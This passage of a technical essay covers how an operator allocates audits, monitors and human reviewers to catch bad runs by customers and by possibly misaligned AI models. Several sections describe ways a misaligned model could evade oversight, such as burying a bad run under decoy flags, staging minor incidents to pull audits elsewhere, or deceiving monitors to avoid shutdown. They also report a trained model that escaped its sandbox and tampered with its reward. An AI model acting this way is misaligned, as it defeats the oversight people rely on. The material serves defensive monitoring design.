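Casheekar and Tangirala turn this into a general rule. Agents that share a neural network form a group. The auditor looks for an order of the groups in which each group's expected fines exceed the rewards it could still earn by staying silent once all earlier groups report. The researchers tested the rule on 24 simulated teams of 64 agents, with eight training runs each. The agents had first learned to stay silent. All allocations had the same budget and total expected fines.

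| How the auditor allocated the audits | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| By the ordering rule | 57.4% | 22 |
| To make silence least profitable for any coalition | 99.6% | 0 |
| As above, with ties settled by the ordering rule | 58.0% | 26 |
| As above, with ties settled by spreading audits evenly | 99.98% | 0 |
| Equally across all agents | 99.98% | 0 |

A run succeeded if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went ahead. The allocation made a difference of about 42 percentage points at no extra cost, but even the better allocations usually failed to produce reliable reporting.

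Agents that share one network but act independently are still harder to teach. With four witnesses for every task, the expected fines must exceed four times the value of the tasks before a fully silent team starts to move towards reporting. In an earlier experiment, a shared network succeeded in none of 48 runs when its agents acted independently, and in all 48 when one random draw decided for all of them. Stronger audits can also deter legitimate work. In one test that started with somewhat less silent agents, quadrupling the budget ended almost all unsafe work, but in half the runs it also ended nearly all legitimate work.

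The agents were small networks in a simple game, and the auditor knew which tasks were unsafe and which agents had witnessed them. Operators of real agents rarely know this much. Still, the results show that a total penalty large enough to deter a rational team may have no effect on a team that is learning.

### People and companies

The operator can impose real penalties on customers, contractors and vendors. It can close a customer's account, end a contractor's employment, or withhold payment from a vendor and keep a deposit. It can also take serious cases to court. How much these penalties deter depends on what the person loses. If a banned customer needs only a new phone number to open another account, they lose only what the number costs. Checking identities and limiting what new accounts can do both increase the loss.

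Slow audits deter less than fast ones done equally often, because a contractor who has already left can't lose the job. Holding back part of a vendor's payment for a few months keeps a penalty available if an audit finds a problem late. Keeping a provider's deposit at risk after it asks to leave has the same purpose.

Some bad runs are unintentional. A penalty may make a careless contractor be more careful, but it won't prevent honest misunderstandings, and it may lead people to hide mistakes they would otherwise report.

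### Whether penalties affect AI models

An operator can shut a model down, retrain it, or reduce its permissions. These could work as penalties even if the model has no feelings. A model that pursues a long-term goal would be less able to achieve it after being shut down or losing permissions, and might no longer pursue it after retraining. If the model understood this and expected the operator to follow through, it would have a reason to behave well. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) similarly argues that computing power, memory and permissions could act as incentives for a lasting AI agent, as pay and authority do for an employee.

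Su sets three conditions for a real incentive: the operator can set it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it affects the agent's decisions. Shutdown may fail the second condition because companies regularly replace their models anyway. The penalty is only the difference between what happens after detection and what would have happened otherwise, so a model that expects retirement in six months would lose at most six months of operation by misbehaving.

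The third condition may also fail. Many agents exist for a single run and keep no memory of it, so later events don't affect them unless they care about other copies or the future of their goal. A model that could achieve its goal in one act would lose nothing if it were punished afterwards. In Su's own theory, sustained effort depends on the agent's identity continuing over time.

The experimental evidence is limited. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, Su found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources the agents received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. But extra resources would help even a model that did not respond to rewards, so this result does not show that the models responded to an incentive. In a separate simulation, Su's full system reduced cheating on measured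 results from 33% to 12%, but the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives.

Casheekar and Tangirala's fines changed their agents' behaviour through training. The agents did not need to foresee a fine, because the training process adjusted them after it. Retraining a model after an incident can work in the same way, and is better seen as repair than as deterrence. However, training only on detected cases may teach a model to avoid detection.

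Threats could even make matters worse. If detection leads to shutdown, a model with long-term goals gains more from deceiving its monitors, and Su accepts that incentives based on continued operation must not encourage self-preservation. Without better evidence, operators should not rely on deterrence. They can still reduce a model's permissions after an incident, because this limits the harm the model can do whether or not it cares about losing them.

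### When no penalty works

If the penalty F is zero, the threshold g/(g + F) becomes 1, so misconduct has a positive expected gain at any detection probability below 100%. A monitor with imperfect recall cannot reach 100%. If the opponent keeps the gain even when caught, certain detection does not deter either. Without a penalty, the operator can only find bad runs, stop or undo them, and correct their cause. Because many copies of an AI model share the same weights, one successful correction can reach all of them, which is not possible with people.

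Deterring customers and catching a misaligned model call for different allocations. To deter customers, the invented operator uses 23,750 of its 50,000 trusted-model checks on office, chat and coding runs. The remaining 26,250 cover every run on the training clusters and 47% of those on production systems, where a misaligned model could do the most harm. In office and chat, a 2% detection probability is enough to deter customers, but it would miss 98% of a misaligned model's bad runs.

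## Human reviewers as the tightest limit

The deterrence calculations, like most of the earlier ones, assume that people finish their audits on time and judge every run correctly. In practice, flagged runs wait for a reviewer, and reviewers make mistakes.

### Queues and delay

Suppose the invented operator's 200 weekly audits come from five reviewers, who each read runs for 30 hours a week and take 45 minutes per run on average. The cascade sends them 181 runs a week, so they have about 10% of their time to spare. Runs still have to wait, because flags arrive at irregular times and some audits take much longer than others. If we treat the team as one fast reviewer, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from flag to verdict as

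W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of flags that arrive in a week and μ is the number of audits the team can finish.

| Flags per week | Average time to a verdict, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 181 | 1.6 |
| 190 | 3 |
| 198 | 15 |
| 199 | 30 |

A team that looks efficient because it is always busy will therefore be slow. The time from a harmful act to its detection also includes any nights and weekends, and the wait before a monitor reads the run.

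If more flags arrive than the team can handle, the queue keeps growing. Suppose the trusted model's false-positive rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. The team then receives 281 flagged runs a week, 81 more than it can read. After ten weeks, 810 runs are waiting, and a new one will wait about four weeks. Even if the operator's policy is still to audit every flagged run, the team reads only 71 of every 100 that arrive. The share of bad runs that a person reads falls from 81% to 58%.

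The order in which the team reads flagged runs also matters. If it reads the oldest first, every new flag from the middle of the third week onwards waits more than a week. If a verdict is useful only within a week, the team's 200 audits are useless from then on. Reading the newest first gives prompt verdicts on about 71% of flags and leaves the rest unread, but an opponent who knew this could keep a bad run from being read by following it with a burst of harmless runs that look suspicious.

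Anthropic had a backlog of this kind in spring 2026, when it was checking training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them during the freeze and reinstated those only after fixing them.

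### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the miss rates as 7% and 30%.

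The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

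The main cause seems to be reluctance to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies found bigger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find.

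These experiments used images, and reading a long transcript is a different task. If the effect carries over, it will matter little for the flagged runs in the cascade, since 45% of them are bad. It could be severe in the random audits of unflagged runs, where about one run in 95,000 is bad. In the earlier example, a year of random audits that found no bad runs gave an upper limit of about 2,900 bad unflagged runs a week. If reviewers miss 30% of bad runs, that limit rises to about 4,100. An operator that tests its reviewers on a set where half the runs are bad will overestimate their recall in these audits.

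### Alert fatigue and dismissed flags

Security teams have long had more alerts than they can read. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands a day and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. A team with too many alerts would miss some even if it were well rested, so this does not prove that burnout causes the misses. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. At one minute per alert, reading them all would take 500 hours a day.

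Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It did not publish how often this happened or why.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not behave this badly in the same simulations, but the company suspects that gaps in its quality control contributed to its real incidents.

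In response, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its monitors more precise by working more closely with the people who build the environments. Stricter criteria could make each review longer. If the invented operator's average audit took 50 minutes instead of 45, its team could finish only 180 a week, one fewer than the number of flags, and the queue would start to grow.

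Reviewers who check an AI's verdicts may also accept them without looking. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this can be rational. In their model, an AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p, and a worker can spend effort e, between 0 and 1, on checking it. In the simplest case, the worker corrects an error with probability e, and the effort costs the worker e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct final answer, the worker's expected payoff is

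R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

This is highest at e = Rp, so the pay needed for a given effort is R = e/p. For an effort of 0.8, the employer must pay 8 units per answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 at 0.1%. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because the worker would usually pass them by copying the AI. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that pays only for accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The proof assumes that workers care only about money and effort, so it does not show how often real reviewers defer to an AI.

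### Priority orders that an opponent can predict

When reviewers can't read every alert, a team that always starts with the most serious type may never reach the others. Suppose 200 alerts about possible data theft and 200 about possible code sabotage arrive each week, and the team can audit only 200. An unnoticed theft does 100 units of harm and an unnoticed sabotage does 60. If the team always reads the theft alerts first, it has no audits left for sabotage, so an opponent can do 60 units of harm that way with no risk of detection.

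If the team instead draws the order in secret each week and puts theft first with probability q, the expected harm is 100(1 − q) from theft and 60q from sabotage. The two are equal at q = 62.5%, which lowers the worst expected harm to 37.5.

Yan and colleagues develop this idea for the problem in Blocki and colleagues' hospital example, improper access to patients' records. Alerts fall into types, such as an employee opening the record of a neighbour or a co-worker. The auditor sets a cap on the audits of each type and a probability for each order of types. On a given day, the auditor draws an order and works through it, moving on when a type reaches its cap or has no alerts left. Unused audits pass to the next type, which is useful because the number of alerts varies from day to day. If Zₜ alerts of type t arrive and the auditor reads nₜ of them, an improper access of that type has a detection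 probability of about

E[nₜ / Zₜ],

the average share of such alerts that the auditor reads. Employees know the caps and probabilities. Each picks the most profitable record to open, or none if the expected penalty is too high.

In a small artificial example with four alert types, about 19 alerts a day and ten audits a day, the best plan caps each type at three audits and picks at random among four orders for auditing them. The first three types can use up nine audits, so the last is usually left with one. Which type comes last is random, so no type is safe for the attacker.

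Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but an approximate method came within about 1% of the best result in the small example. Yan and colleagues used it on 28 workdays of access logs from Vanderbilt, with seven alert types and a random sample of employees and patients. With 90 audits a day, about 21% of the average number of alerts, the auditor's loss fell to zero because no simulated employee could gain from an improper access. Auditing alert types in a fixed order by harm did very poorly, and random orders with the same caps also did worse than the optimised plan at most budgets. The researchers chose the gains and penalties themselves, so a real hospital can't use the 21% to decide how much to audit.

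In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) let the plan change with the waiting alerts. Their attacker is strategic and also sees the current alerts and all past inspections. The method starts with a few simple policies for each side and repeats two steps.

1. Find the best random mixture of the existing policies for each side.
2. Use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture. Add these policies to the lists.

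It stops when neither side can find a better policy. The result is approximate, because the learning step may miss the best response.

The researchers tested the method on recorded network traffic with Suricata, an intrusion detection program. They multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network, which gave about 92,000 per half hour, and in one test the defender could inspect 1,000. The method did 50% better than dividing inspections equally among alert types. Using Suricata's built-in priorities did worse than the equal division.

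The more alerts an attack sets off, the fewer inspections its type needs. In these data, a password-guessing attack adds 1,230 alerts to about 7,200 false ones, so ten random inspections of that type have a 79% chance of catching it. A web attack adds six to about 1,600, so 100 inspections have only a 32% chance. A strict priority order can waste hundreds of inspections on a type where ten would be enough.

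In a second test, on credit card fraud, the new method typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. One alternative, the approach of Yan and colleagues, sometimes did worse than an equal division because it plans for one period at a time. Yan's approach did 8% to 13% better than the new method against an attacker who chose the most damaging frauds, but a more careful attacker could exploit it. When the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could carry out, the new method's results worsened by about 5% for intrusions and less than 10% for fraud.

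### If reviewers miss one bad run in five

In both alert games, as in most allocation models, a human audit is always right. Tong and colleagues also assume that an attack fails if someone inspects one of its alerts in time. For the invented operator, we can instead assume a recall of 80%, which lies between the 70% that Evans and colleagues measured in the clinic and the 88% they measured in the laboratory.

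The cascade sends reviewers 81 of the 100 bad runs each week. They now recognise 65 and clear the other 16, so the system's recall falls from 81% to 65%. With the backlog from the earlier example, it falls to 46%. Better monitors cannot raise recall above 80% if a run counts as caught only when a person confirms it. The 16 missed runs also enter the records as false alarms, which makes the monitors look less accurate than they are.

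### What the remedies cost

**Second readings.** The operator could use its 19 spare audits a week to reread runs that the first reviewer cleared. If reviewers clear all 100 harmless runs as well as the 16 bad ones, about one cleared run in seven is bad. Nineteen second readings would then catch about two more bad runs a week, far more than 19 random audits of unflagged runs would catch. But this would leave no spare audits for finding bad runs that the monitors miss. Rereading all 116 cleared runs would bring the total to 297 audits, well beyond the team's capacity.

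The estimate of two assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. Chen and Howe cite research in which a target missed by one searcher was usually missed by the other too, although later studies have had mixed results on whether double reading helps. At a minimum, the second reviewer should not see the first verdict.

**Planted test cases.** Airports already project false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planted cases also help people find real targets. Students searched for rare letters among similar ones and got feedback only on the planted cases. In one experiment, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The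 planted cases added a third to the work. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared among the planted cases. If an operator plants only data thefts, its reviewers may therefore get no better at finding sabotage.

The time spent on a second reading might do as much good elsewhere. Chen and Howe compared two plans with equal workloads. In one, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The second plan did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from other items. In the more realistic of their two experiments, hits and false alarms both rose, and they did not recommend a clinical trial.

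Planted cases are still useful for measurement because the operator knows the right answers. Ten a week would give 520 results in a year, enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. But the ten extra audits would roughly double the average time to a verdict, from 1.6 to 3.3 working hours. Twenty a week would bring the total to 201 audits, and the queue would grow. Preparing convincing cases also takes work. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names and records, and keep the planted cases out of the hospital's official results.

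**Rotation.** *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare. If so, shorter shifts and changes of task should help, although the proposal is not a test of rotation. If rotation left reviewers half their reading time for flagged runs, the operator would need ten trained people instead of five to keep the same capacity. For the training clusters, all ten would need security clearance.

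**Bonuses for planted errors.** Yin and colleagues avoid ever-rising pay by deliberately making the AI's suggestion wrong in a small share of tasks and paying workers a bonus for correcting it. In the simple model, a worker's optimal effort is e = ρb, where ρ is the share of altered tasks and b is the bonus, however accurate the AI normally is. With 5% of tasks altered, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8. The employer pays an average of 0.64 per task in bonuses, compared with about 80 per task under accuracy-based pay when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Employers can alter the AI's output or reuse its past mistakes. Past mistakes are harder for workers to recognise as tests.

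In simulations with survey and protein data, the full method cost about 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for estimates of the same precision. The simulated workers behaved as the model assumed, so the savings may be different with real people. Some experimental evidence supports using pay to direct attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

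If reviewers only answer "harmful" or "harmless", a reviewer could earn every bonus by calling all runs harmful without reading any of them. The operator therefore also has to plant runs that it knows are harmless and deduct pay for false alarms on them. These harmless runs use up more of the 200 audits.

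## Changing the allocation as results come in

So far, we have assumed that the operator sets its allocation once. In practice, audits bring new findings every week, and the operator can send the next audits wherever the last ones found harm. This catches more bad runs if harm keeps occurring in the same places. But the operator also learns less about the classes it audits less, and its findings depend on where people looked as well as on where the harm was.

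### How early luck can fix an allocation

Suppose an operator has two groups of coding runs, each with 10,000 runs a week, and 2% of the runs in each group are bad. The operator doesn't know this and starts by auditing 100 runs a week from each group. It will find an average of two bad runs per group, but in about 79% of weeks it will find more in one group than in the other by chance.

Suppose the audits find three bad runs in the first group and one in the second. If the operator divides its next 200 audits in proportion to these counts, the groups get 150 and 50. On average, those audits will again find three bad runs in the first group and one in the second. The new results seem to confirm the old ones, and nothing moves the allocation back towards an even split.

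Weighting each find by the inverse of its audit probability removes this bias. In the second week, people read 1.5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, so each find represents about 67 bad runs in the first group and 200 in the second. Three finds in the first group and one in the second therefore both give an estimate of 200 bad runs, or 2%. The estimates are still noisy. At that rate, fifty audits of the second group find nothing in 36% of weeks, and a single estimate of zero could end all audits of that group, as in the case Liu described.

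*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem in software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes. It models the process as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Police visit the area matching a randomly drawn ball, and if they find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to each area is random, and its probabilities depend only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the visits. If one area starts with three balls and the other with one, the first gets 75% of the visits on average.

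If the crime rates in two areas are 10% and 11%, all visits eventually go to the second. This maximises the number of finds, but the police would never notice if the first area became worse. This shift would also take extremely long with rates this close, so in practice the first few finds would affect the allocation more than the real difference in rates.

The researchers also simulated police visits in Oakland, California, using past crime records and estimates of drug use. The area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of visits when paired with the second-highest area, and 61.0% when paired with a random one. When the model learned only from crimes the police found, that area's share approached 100% in both cases. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced this error but did not remove it. Customer complaints could similarly help an AI operator, but only with harm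 that customers notice.

Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by ignoring some finds at random. If 90% of visits go to one area, the program drops 90% of the finds there and 10% of those in the other area. This brought the simulated shares close to the correct ones. It also improved the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although they remained noisy. An operator with only 200 audits a week should weight its finds instead, because it has too few to discard any. Both corrections assume that police or auditors recognise harm equally well everywhere.

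### Finding harm and measuring it with the same audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates the two aims. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and audits other returns because they look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both aims.

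Adaptive Bin Sampling trains a model on past audits to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It groups returns with similar predictions, picks a group with a probability that rises with its average prediction, and then picks a return at random within the group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate for the whole population. One setting controls how strongly the method favours the highest predictions. Another, called the trim, sets a minimum chance of selection for every group.

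The researchers tested the method on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. Each year, the program could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information about each. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in real audits, so the first two years' choices were random. The table shows averages over 20 trials.

| How the program chose audits | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
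|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in revenue among the first four methods are within the margin of error, so measuring the whole population cost little or nothing. But the unbiased estimates varied more. Counting both bias and random variation, the typical error is about 31% for the first version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10% for the second method in the table, which estimates the total from its model's predictions. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method because public agencies often need estimates that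 are guaranteed to be unbiased. An AI operator without that requirement might reasonably accept a small bias for a much steadier estimate, as long as it keeps checking the bias with random audits.

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most unpaid tax, which suggests that deliberate exploration was unnecessary for revenue. The researchers think the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns provided enough variety, but warn that this may not hold in a larger population. Unpaid tax is also much easier to learn about than bad runs, since almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200. The study didn't model whether the audits would change taxpayers' behaviour.

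### Testing a new agent where old logs are thin

When an operator replaces an AI agent, the old agent's logs may contain few examples of what the new one will do. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these gaps audit blind spots. Collecting more logs from the old agent may never fill them, so the researchers add a limited number of trial runs, or probes.

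Let d(s, a) be the share of time the new agent spends in situation s taking action a, with early steps counting for more. Let q(s, a) be the corresponding share in the logs and probes combined. The method chooses probes that minimise the mismatch

Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a).

Ψ is 1 when the two sets of shares are equal, and it grows without limit if the data contain almost no examples of something the new agent often does.

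Suppose the new agent spends half its time using a new tool, but only 1% of the old logs involve that tool. Ψ is then about 25, however many old logs there are. If probes make up 20% of the combined data and the new agent behaves as usual in them, Ψ falls to 2.6. If all the probes use the new tool instead, Ψ falls to 1.5.

Auditors can't start real probes from arbitrary situations, because an agent has to reach each situation first. The method therefore considers only patterns of behaviour that are possible in the environment. It works in rounds, usually three.

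1. Use all the data so far to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. Estimate which situations the new agent will reach.
3. Find the probe behaviour that would reduce the mismatch most, given the data already collected.
4. Run this round's share of the probes, add the results to the data and start the next round.

At the end, the auditor estimates the new agent's average score from all the data, giving each observation the weight d/q.

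Li and colleagues tested this in a small grid maze, a spacecraft-landing game, and a driving simulator that used recorded traffic from the self-driving car company Waymo. The random probes acted fully at random in the maze. In the other two tests, they followed the behaviour in the old logs 80% of the time and acted at random otherwise. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimated score for some of the settings.

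| Test | Logged runs | Probes | Partly or fully random probes | Probes that run the new agent | Adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze (true score 3.0) | 100 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Spacecraft landing (true score about 14) | 1,000 | 20 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The adaptive method's advantage over simply running the new agent is largest when probes are scarce. With 200 probes in the maze, the advantage almost disappears. In the last driving test, the adaptive method did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

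The method estimates an average score, which a disaster in one run out of 100,000 would barely change. Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. The method also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the probes, so it's better suited to ordinary failures of a new agent than to sabotage.

### Learning while an opponent adapts

Online learning theory deals with opponents who react, and it measures performance by regret. Over T rounds, regret is the operator's total loss minus the loss it would have had by using the best single allocation throughout, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero.

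*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) applies this to repeated security games. In each round, the defender announces its coverage rates and an attacker picks the best target. The attackers may come in any order, even the worst possible one, but the defender knows the list of possible attacker types. If the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. If it sees only which target the attacker chose, it has to set aside some rounds for exploration, and regret grows with T^(2/3). *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowers this to √T, even when the number of attackers and targets changes and the defender sees only the combined result. It also proves that no method can improve on √T in general.

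An operator that can't list the possible types of attacker has no guarantee of learning. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which each new attacker does no harm if coverage lies within a certain range, and each range is half of the previous one. The defender can't know which half comes next, so it guesses wrong half the time. Yet one fixed setting lies inside every range, so regret after T rounds is at least T/2, and the average per round never shrinks toward zero. The minimax rates for a single attack, by contrast, don't require a list of types.

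A patient opponent can also mislead the operator on purpose. It might cause several minor incidents in office and chat, wait for the audits to move there, and then act on a production system. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, by Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), deals with this by making the defender respond slowly. If the opponent values each round at γ times the one before, and the defender waits D rounds before using what it learns, the opponent will give up at most

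γᴰ / (1 − γ)

in any round to mislead the defender, where 1 is the most it can gain in a round. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds lowers this to about 0.05. With weekly rounds, however, the operator would be ignoring its findings for almost a year. It's more practical to fix an exposed weakness at once but move audits between classes only every few months.

Fitting a model to past attacks doesn't solve this problem. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that existing models of this kind leave out how attackers adapt after an attack succeeds or fails.

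Das and colleagues prove a similar result for audits of people who may lie about themselves, when the mix of honest types is unknown and changes every round. The organisation knows the payments, penalties and audit cost, which determine the thresholds at which lying stops being worthwhile. It therefore needs to try only about 2m² sets of audit rates for m types, all close to a threshold. It more often picks sets that have done well, and divides each result by the chance of picking that set so that uneven use doesn't distort the comparison. For n people over T rounds, regret grows in proportion to n√(T m² log m).

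These guarantees offer little protection when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose the invented operator had a regret bound of 1,000 × √T over T weeks, where 1,000 is the harm from one bad run on a training cluster. Over 100 weeks, it could suffer 10,000 more units of harm than with the best fixed allocation, an average of 100 a week. All of that could come from ten disasters in the first ten weeks. With perfect checks, the minimax rates limit the expected harm from a single attempt to 9.7 units, starting in the first week. Regret is also measured only against the best fixed allocation, which may itself be poor, and the guarantees are useful only if there are later rounds in which to do better. It makes sense to adjust the rates for frequent, minor misuse by customers as results come in, but to set the rates for training clusters in advance.

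### Comparing the next unit of spending

Results also show whether the operator should move money between logs, model checks and people. It can compare how much harm each would avoid for the next unit spent:

(reduction in undetected harm) / (extra cost).

Moving money from a resource with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio reduces harm. The ratios change as money moves, so the operator has to keep recalculating them.

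The table applies this to the cascade with 100 bad runs a week. A model check costs 1 unit, a human audit costs 500, and reviewers recognise 80% of bad runs. If bad runs are equally common in every class, the average bad run does 11.8 units of harm.

| Situation | Extra spending | Harm avoided per 1,000 units of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers keep up | Model checks of random unflagged runs | 0.1 |
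| Reviewers keep up | Second human readings of cleared runs | 2.6 |
| 281 flags a week, 200 audits | More human audits | 5.4 |
| 281 flags a week, 200 audits | A second model check of every flagged run | about 510 |
| No log of sub-agent calls | A log that costs 10,000 units a week | 13 |

The fourth row assumes that the second model check keeps 90% of the bad runs and removes half of the false alarms. The reviewers' queue then shrinks from 281 runs to 173, and they catch 58 bad runs instead of 46. The second check costs 281 units, while having people read the other 81 flags would cost about 40,000. A team with too much to read may therefore benefit more from a better filter than from more reviewers. If the second check made the same mistakes as the first, though, it would remove no false alarms and wouldn't help.

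In the last row, the log would show the deletion of other people's jobs, which does 200 units of harm a week at this rate of bad runs. Later checks would catch 65% of it. Neither the log nor the checks help here without the other, so the operator should compare combinations of resources as well as single ones. Against a strategic opponent, the operator should also use the largest expected harm the opponent can do instead of the average harm. Extra checks then help only in the classes where that harm is greatest.

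### A minimum rate in every class

Random checks of unflagged runs come last in the table because the ranking is based only on the harm each check is likely to catch next week. An operator that always followed this ranking would cut them first, and would then have no way to notice that a monitor had stopped working. The minimax rates also give the office and chat classes no checks, so a new kind of failure there could continue indefinitely.

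Setting a small minimum rate of checking raises the worst expected loss only slightly. Checking 0.1% of office and chat runs would use 800 of the invented operator's 50,000 weekly model checks. Taking these from the other classes raises the worst expected loss from 9.71 to 9.76. If a fault then makes one office run in 1,000 harmful, perfect checks have a 55% chance of finding a harmful run within a week and a 96% chance within four weeks. With a 1% minimum, the operator would almost certainly find one in the first week, but the worst expected loss would rise to 17.6.

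For small classes, the minimum should be a number of checks instead of a percentage, because 0.1% of 500 runs a week is less than one check. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of runs, the operator needs about 59 checks, however large the class is, assuming each check always detects the fault when it is present. The operator could require 59 checks or 0.1% of runs, whichever is more. Some of these checks should be human audits, because a trusted model's own checks can't show which faults it misses.

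Minimum rates also limit how far an opponent can draw checks away from a class by causing incidents elsewhere. They do little against a single bad run, which has a 99.9% chance of going unchecked when the rate is 0.1%.

### When to reset the estimates

Pooling old results with new ones can hide a change for a long time. Suppose 2,000 audits of an old model found 20 bad runs, a rate of 1%. The operator then introduces a new model, and its first 100 audits find five. The combined rate is 1.2%, although the new model's results suggest 5%.

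The operator can give the old results less weight rather than delete them, since deleting them would leave very little data after every update. If each old audit counts as a twentieth of a new one, the combined estimate is 3%, and it moves closer to the new model's rate with every further audit. The right weight depends on how similar the two models' work is. The mismatch measure of Li and colleagues can help the operator choose it, because it shows which of the new model's activities the old logs barely cover.

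When the operator deploys a new model, it should reset its estimates of both the bad-run rate and the monitors' recall, since the model may fail in new ways that the monitors miss. A new tool or permission also requires new harm figures, but only for the runs that can use it. If the operator changes only a monitor, the rate of bad runs stays the same, but the old estimates of that monitor's recall and false positives no longer apply.

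Until new results arrive, the operator should treat the changed runs as a separate class with a higher minimum rate. For example, it could keep the higher rate until it has 300 clean audits. If the auditors recognise every bad run, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs are bad. The operator can raise the rate on the day of the change, without the delay that protects against opponents who try to mislead it, because it made the change itself.

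## What AI companies reported about their monitoring in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough about how they check their own internal use of AI to put some real numbers into the formulas. The invented operator knows its coverage rates, its monitors' recall and the harm a bad run would do, but outsiders still know much less about real companies.

### Anthropic's sampling rates in July 2026

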